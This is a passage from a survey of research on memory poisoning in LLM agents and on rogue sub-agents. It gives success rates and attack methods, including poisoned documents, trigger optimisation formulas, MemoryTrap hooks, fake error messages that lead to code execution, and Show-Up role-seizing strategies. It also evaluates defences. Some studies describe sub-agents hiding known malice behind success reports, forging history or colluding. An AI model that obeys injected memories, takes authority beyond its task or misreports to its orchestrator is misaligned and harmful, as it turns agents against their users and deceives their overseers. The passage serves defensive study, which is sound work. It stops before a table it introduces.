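Pulipaka and colleagues tested their attack on 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and a false memory. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court cases, patents, emails and code. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned the user's tastes, beliefs or circumstances, such as a preference for a certain brand. In the other 200, the memory was meant to change what an agent does, for instance by making it leave a liability clause out of job offers.

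The attacker used the same passage each time, changing only the memory to be stored. The passage came from an automated search in which one language model proposed passages, a small stand-in model processed documents containing them, and a critic explained why the unsuccessful ones failed. The search yielded 30 promising candidates, and the researchers picked the one that worked best on two Claude models. The chosen passage is written to look like a message from the user and asks the agent to save something before finishing the task.

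In a side test of 20 variants, direct requests to save the information worked 97.5% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 24.2% on Claude Haiku 4.5, while indirect hints worked 8.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and never on Haiku. Hermes stored 64.5% of plain false facts that came with no request. Stating a false fact without asking the agent to save it is apparently a much stronger attack on an agent instructed to save whatever looks useful than on one that waits for a request.

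The table gives the main results for agents that write their own memories. The "acted on" figures come from a separate test of 400 of the false memories. The researchers placed each one in the model's context and gave the model either a related or an unrelated task.

| Model | Tastes and beliefs: written | Acted on (related / unrelated) | Agent actions: written | Acted on (related / unrelated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
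| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% / 0% | 97.0% | 83% / 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% / 0% | 91.5% | 79% / 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% / 2% | 6.5% | 60% / 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% / 5% | 67.0% | 89% / 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% / 5% | 81.0% | 82% / 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 85% / 6% | 88.5% | 80% / 11% |

Some products use a separate memory manager that watches the conversation and writes the memories. This lowered the rate for every model, including from 91.5% to 46.5% for GPT-5.5 on agent actions.

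Much of the difference between models in the table comes from the harness. The researchers imitated each company's own product, including its system prompt, memory tool and way of presenting uploaded files, then swapped these setups on 100 cases. GPT-5.5 stored 97% of the false memories in the GPT-style setup, 3% in the Claude-style one and 1% in the Gemini-style one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 36% in its own setup and 77% in the GPT-style one. Its failure rate on agent actions also rose, from 6% to 56%, though GPT-5.5 reached 94% on the same cases. The model also matters, then, but a company that moved a resistant model into a different harness could lose most of the protection.

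Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 poisoned documents on each of four live products, choosing documents that had already worked on the same model in the laboratory. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. The test shows that laboratory successes mostly carry over to real products, but not how often a new attack would work. For example, Claude saved all six of the agent-action memories in this test, although only 6.5% of such attacks had succeeded on it in the laboratory.

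### When the memory comes back

A stored memory has no effect until it returns to the agent's context. Pulipaka and colleagues had a separate model choose which memories to retrieve for each new request. The model retrieved the false memory 90% to 98% of the time when the request was related to it. For unrelated requests, the rate was 3% to 8% for tastes and beliefs and 13% to 18% for agent actions.

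Many other retrieval systems compare embeddings and always return a fixed number of the closest memories, however poor the match. With 40 to 60 memories in the store and five returned each time, such a system retrieved the false agent-action memories in at least 98% of cases, even for unrelated requests. An instruction about handling files is probably a passable match for almost any office task.

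An attacker can improve the odds by rewording the memory. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote a set *Q* of requests that a victim might plausibly make, then searched for the rewording *m̃* with the highest average similarity to them:

(1/|*Q*|) Σ sim(*e*(*m̃*), *e*(*q*)), summed over the requests *q* in *Q*

Here *e* converts text to an embedding and *sim* measures how close two embeddings are. A second model rejected any rewording that changed the meaning. The attacker only needs to guess the general subject of a future request, which isn't hard when the target is a billing team.

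The paper's headline figure, that retrieved memories caused the intended action in 60% to 89% of evaluations, applies only to related tasks. On unrelated tasks, the models acted on the memory 6% to 17% of the time. If Ines asks for an export, a note about where exports go looks like helpful background, and the agent can follow it while still doing what she asked. If she asks for a meeting summary, the note is irrelevant. Memories designed to leak data had the highest rate of use in every model. When the models didn't use a memory, they usually ignored it without telling the user, which left it in place for the next task. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused openly with any regularity, in 49 of 200 runs.

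A false memory can also change which tools an agent uses and in what order. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, planted an instruction in agents' memory to prefer the risky version of a tool, then let the agents choose between it and a safe version. Across three models and two agent frameworks, the agents used the risky tool in at least 97.2% of trials, compared with none when the memory was clean. Memories that changed the order of steps, such as making a payment before the required check, worked in 52.8% to 69.4% of trials. A list of approved tools wouldn't catch this reordering, because every tool in the sequence is allowed.

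In every trial, the agent also continued to choose a risky tool after an explicit correction from the user. A correction changes only the current conversation, so the false note stays in the memory store. These rates are higher than those of Pulipaka and colleagues, perhaps because both versions of a tool do the same job, so the agent can follow the false memory and still complete the task.

### Why the three rates don't simply multiply

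To estimate the overall risk for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on related agent tasks, one might multiply its rates for writing, retrieval and use:

0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.037, or 3.7%

Pulipaka and colleagues also followed individual attacks from start to finish, and report 3.0%. The two figures are close, but partly by luck. The correct formula is

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(acted on | written and retrieved)

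The last two terms apply only to memories that the agent actually stored. The 94% and 60% come from the separate test, which used a balanced sample of false memories whether or not Sonnet would have stored them, because Sonnet stored too few to measure the later stages reliably. But the memories that a cautious model does store may be unusual. For instance, they may look more innocent and so be more likely to influence the agent later.

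The start-to-finish result fits this idea. Sonnet stored 3 of the 100 false memories, then retrieved and acted on all three. Three cases are too few to show that the true rate of use is 100% instead of 60%. The 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is about 0.6% to 8.5%, which includes 3.7%.

The start-to-finish analysis also seems to use a somewhat weaker version of the attack. GPT-5.4 stored 81% of the agent-action memories in that analysis and 97% in the main test. Multiplying its separate rates gives 79%, but its start-to-finish rate was 63%. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 had start-to-finish rates between 60% and 66%. For unrelated tasks, no model's rate exceeded 5%. An attacker who can try several passages does a little better. Sonnet's rate on related tasks rose from 3% to 8% when success with any one passage counted.

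Zang and colleagues ran four existing attacks on four memory systems and found that the stages interfere with each other, which is another reason to distrust multiplied rates. Rewording the text to improve retrieval cut the share of attacks that the agent stored properly from 59.4% to 47.3%. The memory system's rewriting then removed some of the words added for retrieval, which lowered the retrieval rate from 93.1% to 77.9%. The estimated share of attacks that get through both stages is about 55% if the two higher rates are multiplied, but about 37% if the two lower ones are.

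PipePoison, an attack built by the same researchers, takes this into account. It runs each draft of the false memory through a complete copy of an agent, finds the stage where the draft most often fails and revises the text for that stage. Across 12 combinations of agent and memory system, an average of 73.4% of its attacks changed the agent's behaviour as intended, about 19 percentage points more than the best earlier method. In every test, the false memory had to compete with 1,000 genuine entries in the agent's memory, including the correct answers.

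### Telling the model not to save

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to form memories from documents. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four versions:

- a short warning at the end of the system prompt
- a longer warning that an automated search had refined against attacks
- markers around the document, with a reminder after it that the content is untrusted
- the short warning and the markers together

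They then reran the search for a hostile passage with the defence switched on, so that the attacker could adapt to it. When the defence used markers, the search produced passages that imitated them, which made the end of the untrusted text hard for the model to detect.

The table shows how often each model stored a false memory about tastes and beliefs, first under the original attack and then under the adapted one.

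| Model | Short warning | Refined warning | Markers | Short warning and markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% → 93.2% | 0% → 2.6% | 69.6% → 84.0% | 16.0% → 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% → 90.4% | 1.2% → 15.2% | 4.6% → 4.8% | 1.8% → 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0% → 6.6% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.6% → 98.8% | 6.2% → 64.6% | 4.8% → 3.2% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
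| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.4% → 96.6% | 0.4% → 25.2% | 78.8% → 67.4% | 68.2% → 56.4% |

Gemini shows how much a few sentences can do. It stored 88.6% of these memories with no defence and none with the short warning. The same warning did almost nothing for the GPT models, Kimi or DeepSeek. The refined warning looked like a general solution until the attacker adapted, and then Kimi stored 64.6% of the false memories. (For DeepSeek under the same warning, the paper's text gives 21.8% where its table has 25.2%.)

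The adapted figures understate the worst case. In several cells the adapted attack did worse than the original, and a real attacker would use whichever worked better. Kimi's 3.2% with markers also appears to depend on the hostile passage being at the end of the document. In a follow-up on a smaller sample, moving the passage to about a quarter of the way through raised Kimi's rate from 3% to 61%, while GPT-5.5's rose only from 4% to 8%.

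With the warnings in place, the models still saved what users asked them to remember in all but one of 840 direct requests. But the test covered only direct requests, so it couldn't show the main drawback of the refined warning, which permits a save only when the user's own typed message asks for one. An agent like Claude Code is supposed to notice and save useful facts unprompted, and this rule would prevent that.

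A separate model can also scan documents before the agent reads them. The best scanner in the study, Gemma-4-26B, found nearly all the hostile passages and raised no false alarms on clean documents. The passages came from 20 fixed templates, so the result is weak evidence that the scanner would catch an attacker who is trying to evade it.

### Memory systems that rewrite what they store

Many memory systems don't keep the text they receive. Mem0, for example, has a language model pick out the important facts, write them up as short entries and merge them with what it already holds. This breaks attacks that depend on exact wording, although it wasn't designed as a defence. Wang and colleagues found that the system may drop a trigger that looks like noise, store the trigger and the harmful claim as separate entries, or rephrase the trigger so that it no longer matches.

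They tested MINJA and a version of AgentPoison adapted to work through conversation on three memory systems of this kind, using personal, medical and financial assistants. AgentPoison worked 0% to 31% of the time and MINJA 1% to 26%. On a plain store that kept text word for word, AgentPoison worked 43% to 72% of the time and MINJA 6% to 45%.

Their own attack, MemPoison, is designed to survive the rewriting. Its trigger resembles the name of a person, place or organisation, because a model that paraphrases a sentence usually leaves names unchanged. The attack also puts the trigger and the harmful claim in one sentence that makes no sense without both. In Ines's case, the trigger could be the name of an invented shipping agent, and the harmful claim could be that payments for invoices handled by this agent go to a particular bank account.

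The attacker chooses the exact name by an automated search on their own computer. Let *xᵢ* be sample texts that contain the trigger, *E* the function that turns text into an embedding, *μ* the average embedding of those texts, and *cₙ* the centres of the main clusters of ordinary text. The search looks for a name-like trigger that makes two quantities small:

concentration = average of ‖*E*(*xᵢ*) − *μ*‖²

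isolation = average of max(0, *δ* − ‖*E*(*xᵢ*) − *cₙ*‖)

A low concentration value means that all texts with the trigger are close together, so a request containing the trigger will retrieve the planted note. Isolation is zero when those texts are at least a distance *δ* from ordinary ones, which keeps other requests from retrieving the note.

With one planted entry among 2,000 genuine ones, MemPoison succeeded 77% to 95% of the time across the three systems and three assistants. When the trigger and the claim were not joined, the success rate on Mem0 fell to zero. Attacks still succeeded 77% to 89% of the time when another model paraphrased everything before storage.

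These rates assume that the later request contains the trigger, a requirement that document attacks had removed. Ines would have to mention the invented shipping agent or open another document that does. The note stays inactive the rest of the time, so she is less likely to notice it through odd behaviour.

Wang and colleagues also tested MemPoison on Hermes with seven models. They typed the false memory into the ordinary chat window as if it were the user's preference, so the test covers attackers who can write as the user but not attacks through a stranger's document. Three models followed the planted medical advice every time, and GPT-5.4 did so 71% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 12% of the time, mainly because it stored only 20% of the false memories.

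In an earlier test, a separate memory system stored the information, and Opus only answered questions using the retrieved memories. It followed the false memory 88% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar pattern in *Hidden in Memory*, where it rarely stored instructions meant to change an agent's actions but followed 60% of them once they were in its context and related to the task. Both models were much more likely to reject a claim when deciding whether to save it than when they later retrieved it from memory.

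## Memory poisoning in deployed products and the defences against it

Companies already try to plant memories in other people's AI assistants as a form of advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts written to influence what an assistant remembers. The prompts came from 31 real businesses in fields such as finance, health and legal services, including one that sold security products.

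The usual method is a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Many assistants accept links that fill in the user's message, so clicking the button opens the assistant with a prompt already written. The prompt requests a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts added a full sales pitch. Ready-made tools such as CiteMET, a free software package, produce these buttons, so a company needs little technical skill to add one.

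When a link fills in the prompt, the instruction arrives in the user's own message rather than as outside content, as it would from a poisoned attachment. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a refined warning that lets an agent save a memory when the user's typed message asks for it. An agent following that rule could easily accept a prompt filled in by a link, and a label recording who supplied the memory would name the user. To avoid this, the harness could mark text that came from a link, or show the whole prompt and wait for the user to send it.

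Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how often an assistant saved the recommendation or whether anyone bought something because of it. It reports that results varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported behaviours no longer worked. Its examples of serious harm, such as a finance chief signing a cloud contract because of poisoned advice, are hypothetical. Microsoft also warns that if an assistant trusts an ordinary website, it may also trust comments that strangers have posted there.

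### MemoryTrap

Cisco demonstrated a more forceful attack on Claude Code, which a member of its team calls MemoryTrap in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*. The user asks the agent to set up a repository that includes a hostile software package. The agent offers to install the project's packages, the user approves, and a script in the hostile package runs during installation. The script overwrites the memory files of every project on the computer. It also installs a hook that adds the attacker's text to the context before every prompt, and changes the user's settings to turn auto memory back on if they had disabled it.

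In one test, a developer asked the poisoned agent where to store an access key. The agent recommended a source file that the whole team would receive, and gave no security warning.

The version of Claude Code that Cisco tested loaded memory into the system prompt, where text has the most authority. As of version 2.1.50, Claude Code no longer does this. A false note in memory now has less authority, but a script can still write one. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the machine, including any script that runs under it, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

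That position is partly reasonable, because a script with Ines's permissions could steal her keys without touching the agent's memory. But memory gives the attacker persistence in a place few people check, and the notes would remain if Ines removed the package. Cisco's test doesn't show how much of the effect came from memory, since the hook could have supplied the same instructions.

Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an interview with one of the Cisco researchers, describes a single poisoned memory spreading to other users and to sub-agents. Cisco's own account demonstrates spread across projects and sessions, and lists bad practices reaching teammates as a possible result of an attack.

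Unit 42 had shown a similar effect without running any script on the victim's machine. According to *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the team used indirect prompt injection to alter the session summaries of an agent on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI applications. The hostile instructions carried over into later sessions.

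### Criminal use

In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says that attackers are not yet using memory poisoning widely and that most demonstrations come from researchers.

The closest criminal cases to memory poisoning involve instruction files, which an agent reads much as it reads memory but normally doesn't write. In May 2026, researchers at the security firm Socket found a campaign they called TrapDoor, with more than 34 malicious packages that stole cryptocurrency wallets and cloud credentials. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) reports that the packages also planted altered CLAUDE.md files to make coding assistants act against their users.

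In October, TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* described a hostile instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like engineering notes but contained instructions for the agent to install malware and send out session tokens, which let a thief use accounts that are already logged in. Forever Security, the firm that found the file, says it stopped the attack before any meaningful damage. It suspects a compromised website put the file there but couldn't confirm it.

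Neither case is a confirmed example of criminals getting an agent to save a false memory. A defence that filters what the agent saves would never examine these files.

### Emails from colleagues and strangers

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) studied office assistants that save what they learn from incoming emails and calendar invitations. Their attack, GhostWriter, needs only one message. They distinguish internal senders, such as employees, contractors and vendors, from outsiders who know only what is public. An internal sender can mention real colleagues and projects, which makes a false message more convincing. But the study doesn't report separate success rates for the two groups, so it doesn't show how much this knowledge helps.

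The researchers tested 16 scenarios on five memory systems with four models. The agents stored about 98% of the false memories, and the memories changed the agents' behaviour about 60% of the time. The storage rate is high partly because most of these systems save nearly everything they receive.

Polite messages were the hardest to detect. One introduced a new colleague who handled records, and asked the recipient to include her when sending contracts. PromptArmor, one of the injection filters Dash and colleagues tested, flagged 85% of messages written as orders but only 6% of those written as polite updates.

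### When memory already holds correct information

Attack tests often start with an empty memory, which favours the attacker. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the MINJA attack on an agent that looks up medical records for hospital staff and keeps one memory for all of them. The attacker wanted questions about one patient to return another patient's data.

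With an empty memory, the attack worked 62% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers added six genuine entries, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates fell to 6.7% and 0%. Retrieving ten entries for each question instead of three raised the rates to 38% and 27%.

These results cast doubt on MINJA's original success rate of over 70%, but the test was narrow. It used one pair of patients, two small models and a retrieval system that compares spelling. In that system, a question that names only the targeted patient matches genuine entries about that patient more closely than a false entry that also contains another patient's number. A system that compares meaning might retrieve the false entry more often.

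The paper also argues that the attack would be very hard in a real hospital system because it holds millions of records. The number of records probably matters less than whether genuine entries on the same subject compete with the false one. For example, Wang and colleagues' trigger attack still worked with 2,000 genuine entries in memory.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed one poisoned tool result over up to 60 sessions. The attacker adds an instruction to something the agent reads in the first session and then does nothing more. The instruction might be to send $10 to a particular account or to recommend a certain hotel. The table shows results for instructions that an automated search tuned to each memory system, using GPT-5.6 Luna. The first three columns of figures cover runs that started with an empty memory and stayed within one kind of work, such as banking.

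| Memory system | Later tasks in which the attack worked | Runs in which it worked at least once | Poisoned retrievals that included a later copy | Runs in which it worked, with about 50 earlier conversations in memory and mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0% | 71.0% | 62.8% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 9.3% | 30.1% | 37.3% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 46.3% | 50.5% | 53.5% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 39.8% | 46.1% | 21.8% |
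| Memora | 29.8% | 66.7% | 52.3% | 45.2% |

The copies arise because the agent saves a record of each session. If it follows the false instruction and makes a payment, the record of that payment can serve as a precedent next time. Some systems also rewrite old notes when new ones arrive, which can spread the instruction further. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching notes make the instruction look like established practice. This is plausible, but an attack that works more often also leaves more copies, so the figures don't show whether the copies make the attack more successful or just result from its success.

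Adding about 50 harmless conversations beforehand made every system retrieve the false instruction less often, which supports the medical study's main point. The attack then worked in at most 5.3% of later tasks. But in Memora it still worked at least once in 45% of runs, and an attacker may need only one fraudulent payment.

### Checking a note before the agent saves it

Dash and colleagues found that saving and retrieving memories freely helps agents with long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities. Defences try to limit those opportunities when the agent saves a memory, while the memory is in storage, and when the agent retrieves it or acts on it.

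The simplest check on memory writes is to ask the user. At Calder Freight, a dialog showing "copy billing exports to the auditors' upload site" and the name of the source PDF would let Ines object. The harness would have to show this dialog itself, because a document can exploit a "yes" typed in the conversation, as in Dash and colleagues' conditional attacks. None of these studies measured how often people would notice a false note, or how soon they would start approving everything.

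Source labels make part of this decision automatic. Torres and colleagues built a defence called AM-Sentry, in which a language model scores each proposed note before the agent saves it. The middle of its three versions uses two formulas:

usefulness *U* = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r*

vulnerability *V* = *t* × (1 − *o*)

Here *u* is how useful the note will be later and *r* is how reliable it seems. The value of *t* depends on the kind of note: 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a fact. The value of *o* depends on the source: 1 for the user, 0.8 for a colleague, 0.5 for a client, 0.2 for an untrusted sender and 0 for an unknown source. The agent saves the note if *U* is above 0.4 and *V* is below 0.6.

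An instruction from an untrusted sender gets a *V* of 0.8, so the agent rejects it, but the same instruction from a colleague gets 0.2 and passes. False contact details get at most 0.1 whoever sends them, so they pass too. They also pass the usefulness test if the model considers them essential, because *U* is then at least 0.6 even when *r* is zero. An outsider's message replacing a supplier's email address could therefore pass both tests. In the experiments, this version still admitted at least 70% of the false memories on the GPT and Gemini models.

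The strictest version uses a seven-point checklist and rejects any note that the scoring model rates as potentially harmful. A second model then checks for signs that the attacker has manipulated the first. This version admitted an average of 15% of the false memories on three models but 77% on Llama 3.1 8B, which struggled with the checklist. Both versions treat internal senders as more trustworthy than outsiders, which favours attackers who can already write the most convincing messages.

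### Contradictions and expiry

A memory system can also check whether a new note is consistent with those it already holds. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this check and other defences in *MemPoison: Uncovering Persistent Memory Threats and Structural Blind Spots in LLM Agents*. Their benchmark, which is unrelated to the trigger attack of the same name, has 1,227 cases, which they ran on ten models. Some cases use a single false note. Others split a claim into harmless-looking pieces, such as "we have two deployment environments", "the new one is faster" and the attacker's address for the new one. In a third kind, the note has no effect until a particular task comes up, such as the month-end report.

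| Defence | Single false note: attack success | Claim split into pieces: attack success | Note that waits for a task: attack success | Correct answers with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| A model judges each note before saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues' trust scores | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% | 93.0% |
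| Favouring reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

Gao and colleagues argue that notes that stay dormant until a particular task comes up inherently bypass checks made before saving. But in their own results, a model that judged each note cut the success rate of these attacks from 76.7% to 19.2%. An order to secretly send the month-end report to an outside address, for example, already looks suspicious when it arrives.

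The combined defences reduce accuracy by less than one percentage point. This figure measures whether the agent still answered the test question correctly, and doesn't count useful notes that it failed to save. A consistency check can't find a contradiction if the agent has no earlier note on the subject, and honest updates can contradict old notes too. For example, when a supplier really does change its bank account, the new note conflicts with the old one just as a fraudulent note would.

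Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues gave each note a trust score between 0 and 1 that falls as the note ages. In their tests, the scoring was too strict with one model and too lenient with another. With GPT-4o mini, the system rejected all 23 proposed notes, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, including 54 malicious ones, and gave every accepted note a perfect score. The score also depends partly on comparing the agent's answers with known correct ones, which a working hospital wouldn't have.

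Neither test provides much evidence about expiry. The first left no notes to expire, and in the second the age-adjusted scores would have removed none of the 82. If trust halves every 90 days and the agent ignores notes scoring below 0.5, a false note that starts at 1 remains usable for 90 days, and the attack on Ines needed only two weeks. A shorter limit would also remove true notes, such as the one about how the finance team counts re-sent invoices. Copies like those in MemoryDojo weaken expiry further, because each new copy starts with a new date.

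### Checks at retrieval and before an action

AM-Sentry adds a second check when the agent retrieves a memory. A model compares the memory with the current request and drops the memory if it is irrelevant, contradicts trusted information, or contains an order or unverifiable claim from an untrusted source. When this check was combined with the strictest saving policy, GhostWriter succeeded less than 12% of the time on average on three models, and 20% of the time on Llama.

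Torres and colleagues measured how much the defence reduced performance on a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events, including changed meetings and deadlines. On the memory system A-Mem, answers scored 0.01 to 0.04 lower on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely an answer matches a reference. ExpeL, which stores past action plans, lost more performance as the policy became stricter. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence. Some of the warnings in *Hidden in Memory* failed much more often once the attacker adapted to them, so 12% is probably a best case.

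Source labels did little on their own to stop attacks at retrieval. In Gao and colleagues' tests, favouring reliable sources cut the success rate of attacks split into pieces from 51.7% to 17.0%, but barely affected the other two kinds of attack. A split attack fails if the agent doesn't retrieve every piece, whereas a single false note only has to be retrieved once.

The last chance to stop an attack is just before the agent acts. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues suggest checking a claimed change of patient number against a database that the agent can't alter. Calder Freight could similarly check bank accounts against its supplier records and upload sites against a list of approved domains. Such a check works however the false note got into memory. How much it disrupts legitimate work depends on how often the records are out of date, which these studies didn't measure. It can't stop the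 biased recommendations Microsoft found, because they involve no payment or upload that the harness could block.

### Detection and clean-up

Ines's agent uploads the March export two weeks after reading the PDF that caused the upload. By then, Claude Code may have deleted the transcript of that earlier session but kept the note. Microsoft's sample searches for suspicious links can also miss older evidence, because they cover one week of logs and can go back 30 days at most.

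Monitoring each step as it happens may not help either. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks. Checks on individual steps missed attacks that waited for a trigger or changed the agent's behaviour gradually, because these often looked normal until late in the run.

Investigators first need to know where the false memory came from. In Help Net Security's *If you do one security check this quarter, make it agent memory* (2026), Chris Latimer, who runs the memory company Vectorize, says they should check whether it came from a connected service, a tool result or an insider. He also found access keys and confidential documents stored in plain text in the memory of his own coding agents, so anyone who copies a memory store as evidence may also be copying secrets.

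Removing a false memory works well once someone has found it. When Gao and colleagues withheld the poisoned notes from the agent, 89% to 96% of the corrupted answers became correct. But they knew which notes to remove, including every piece of a split claim. Clearing the memory isn't enough after an attack like MemoryTrap, because the hook would keep adding the attacker's text.

Copies of a false note are harder to deal with. A cautious rule would delete every note from a session in which the agent had read the false one. In MemoryDojo, A-MEM saved one note per session and retrieved the false instruction in about 90% of later sessions, even before the attacker had tuned it. The rule would therefore delete about nine in ten of the later notes, most of them probably genuine. If each note recorded which earlier notes the agent had read, investigators could find the ones at risk, but they would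 still have to check which were true.

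## Rogue sub-agents: how a subordinate agent gains authority

A sub-agent begins with very little authority. The orchestrator gives it one part of a task, and in Claude Code its report comes back under a header stating that nothing inside carries the user's approval. But the orchestrator often has only that report to use when deciding what to do next. A sub-agent that can sway this decision may be given work or information it was never meant to have, or cause actions that nobody intended.

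Suppose Ines's agent splits the invoice problem among three sub-agents. One traces the billing code and another reads the customers' emails. A third, which belongs to Calder Freight's payment provider, looks up which invoices customers have paid.

### Three origins

The payment provider's sub-agent could be hostile from the start, if whoever wrote its instructions wants more of Calder Freight's data than the job requires. The email reader could work as intended until it opens a message containing hidden instructions. The sub-agent tracing the code could go wrong without any attacker, for example by changing live billing records because that looks like the quickest way to finish.

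Calder Freight's options for dealing with each agent depend partly on who runs it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. Calder Freight can read and change the instructions of the two sub-agents it set up. It has only a contract with the payment provider, and it wouldn't have even that with an agent found on the open internet.

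Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, offer a definition that fits all three origins. Let *T*(*q*) be the smallest set of actions that would fulfil the user's request *q*. An agent escalates its privileges if it takes any action *τ* for which

*τ* ∉ *T*(*q*)

Tool calls and messages to other agents both count as actions. The definition doesn't mention motive, but to limit the scope of their study, the researchers assume that agents go beyond the necessary actions only when an attacker prompts them to. This excludes the sub-agent that edits live records unprompted. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody normally has a list of the necessary actions in advance.

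In one demonstration, a hostile sub-agent and a hijacked one did the same damage. A user installs a search agent from an outside developer in a system that also has an agent that controls the front-door lock. The search agent can't operate the lock, but its hidden instructions tell it to ask the lock agent to open the door before every search, and the lock agent complies. The researchers got the same result with a benign search agent by planting the request in content it retrieved. In both cases the lock agent is a confused deputy.

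### Why an orchestrator trusts reports it cannot check

To verify a sub-agent's report, the main agent would have to read the same files itself, and delegating would then save no effort. The report alone can't show whether it is accurate, for the same reason that Dong and colleagues' progress files couldn't.

A sub-agent's reports also direct the orchestrator's work. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) separates the data that sub-agents return, such as the text of a file, from metadata, such as error messages and progress updates. The orchestrator uses the metadata to choose the next step. If it ignored error messages, it couldn't recover from ordinary failures.

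Their attack exploits this. The user asks the system to open a file or web page whose text imitates an error message, claiming that the file will open only if it is run as a program. The sub-agent that reads files passes this on as an error, so the attacker's instruction looks like a status update from a trusted part of the system. The orchestrator then tells another sub-agent to run the file, which gives the attacker control of the machine. No agent in the chain is hostile, and the file reader has reported what it found fairly accurately.

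The researchers tested three open-source frameworks with four models from 2024. When the attack began on a web page, the system ran the malicious program in 45% to 64% of trials, averaged across models. These averages aren't fully reliable, because one of them, 58%, is lower than the result for every model it covers (60% to 100%). Among the individual models, GPT-4o never ran such a program when the user asked for it directly, but it did so in 58% to 90% of trials when the request came as a fake error.

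A refusal by one sub-agent didn't always stop the attack. In one run, the coding sub-agent declined to write malicious code. The file reader then wrote some, with a comment warning against running it, and the sub-agent that runs code ran it anyway. In several other runs, a sub-agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings next to it, but told the orchestrator only that it had succeeded.

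Triedman and colleagues present this as a different kind of attack from indirect prompt injection, partly because three known injection templates almost never worked on the same systems. But it meets both of Siu and colleagues' conditions for an injection, and the comparison shows only that a fake error worked far better than the older templates. The study can't show whether the same attack would work on current models, but two studies from autumn 2026 found that current orchestrators trust sub-agents too readily in other ways.

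### The Show-Up Attack

*The Show-Up Attack* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which a sub-agent tries to get involved in tasks that have nothing to do with it. The setting is phone assistants that coordinate agents supplied by different apps. An app's owner might want its agent to take part in as many tasks as possible, either to collect personal data or to keep the brand in front of the user.

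The test system has one orchestrator and nine sub-agents, which handle payments, photos, food delivery, messages, email, bookings, shopping, web research and daily planning. Each can use only its own tools, so the delivery agent can place a food order but can't pay for it. The attacker controls at least one sub-agent and can send messages through it or publish a web page, but can't change any agent's instructions, tools or memory.

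Zhang and colleagues assembled 188 tasks, 155 of them adapted from two existing benchmarks. They ran each task without an attack and reviewed the record to decide which sub-agents the task needed. Sending Bob a good-morning message, for example, needs only the message agent. In the main experiments, the attacker could act during one task that properly belonged to it. Two to four ordinary tasks followed, with no further attack messages.

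The researchers tried six strategies:

- Bare claim: the sub-agent announces that its role has expanded and asks to receive future tasks first.
- Forged history: it supplies invented records of earlier tasks that went through it.
- Forged task: it pretends that its own task is still running and that later requests are part of it.
- Deceived peers: it misleads honest sub-agents into recommending it to the orchestrator.
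- Colluding peers: other hostile sub-agents refuse to work unless the request comes through the attacker.
- Web evidence: it asks the orchestrator to confirm its new role on a web page that the attacker controls.

An attack counted as successful if the sub-agent took part in a later task outside its role, either by advising the orchestrator on who should do the work or by taking over the task and delegating it to others. The sub-agent didn't have to steal anything or spoil the result.

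The table shows success rates when the same model ran every agent. The last column gives the share of tasks the system still completed correctly under attack, first for the three strategies that rely only on the attacker's own messages, then for the three that involve other agents.

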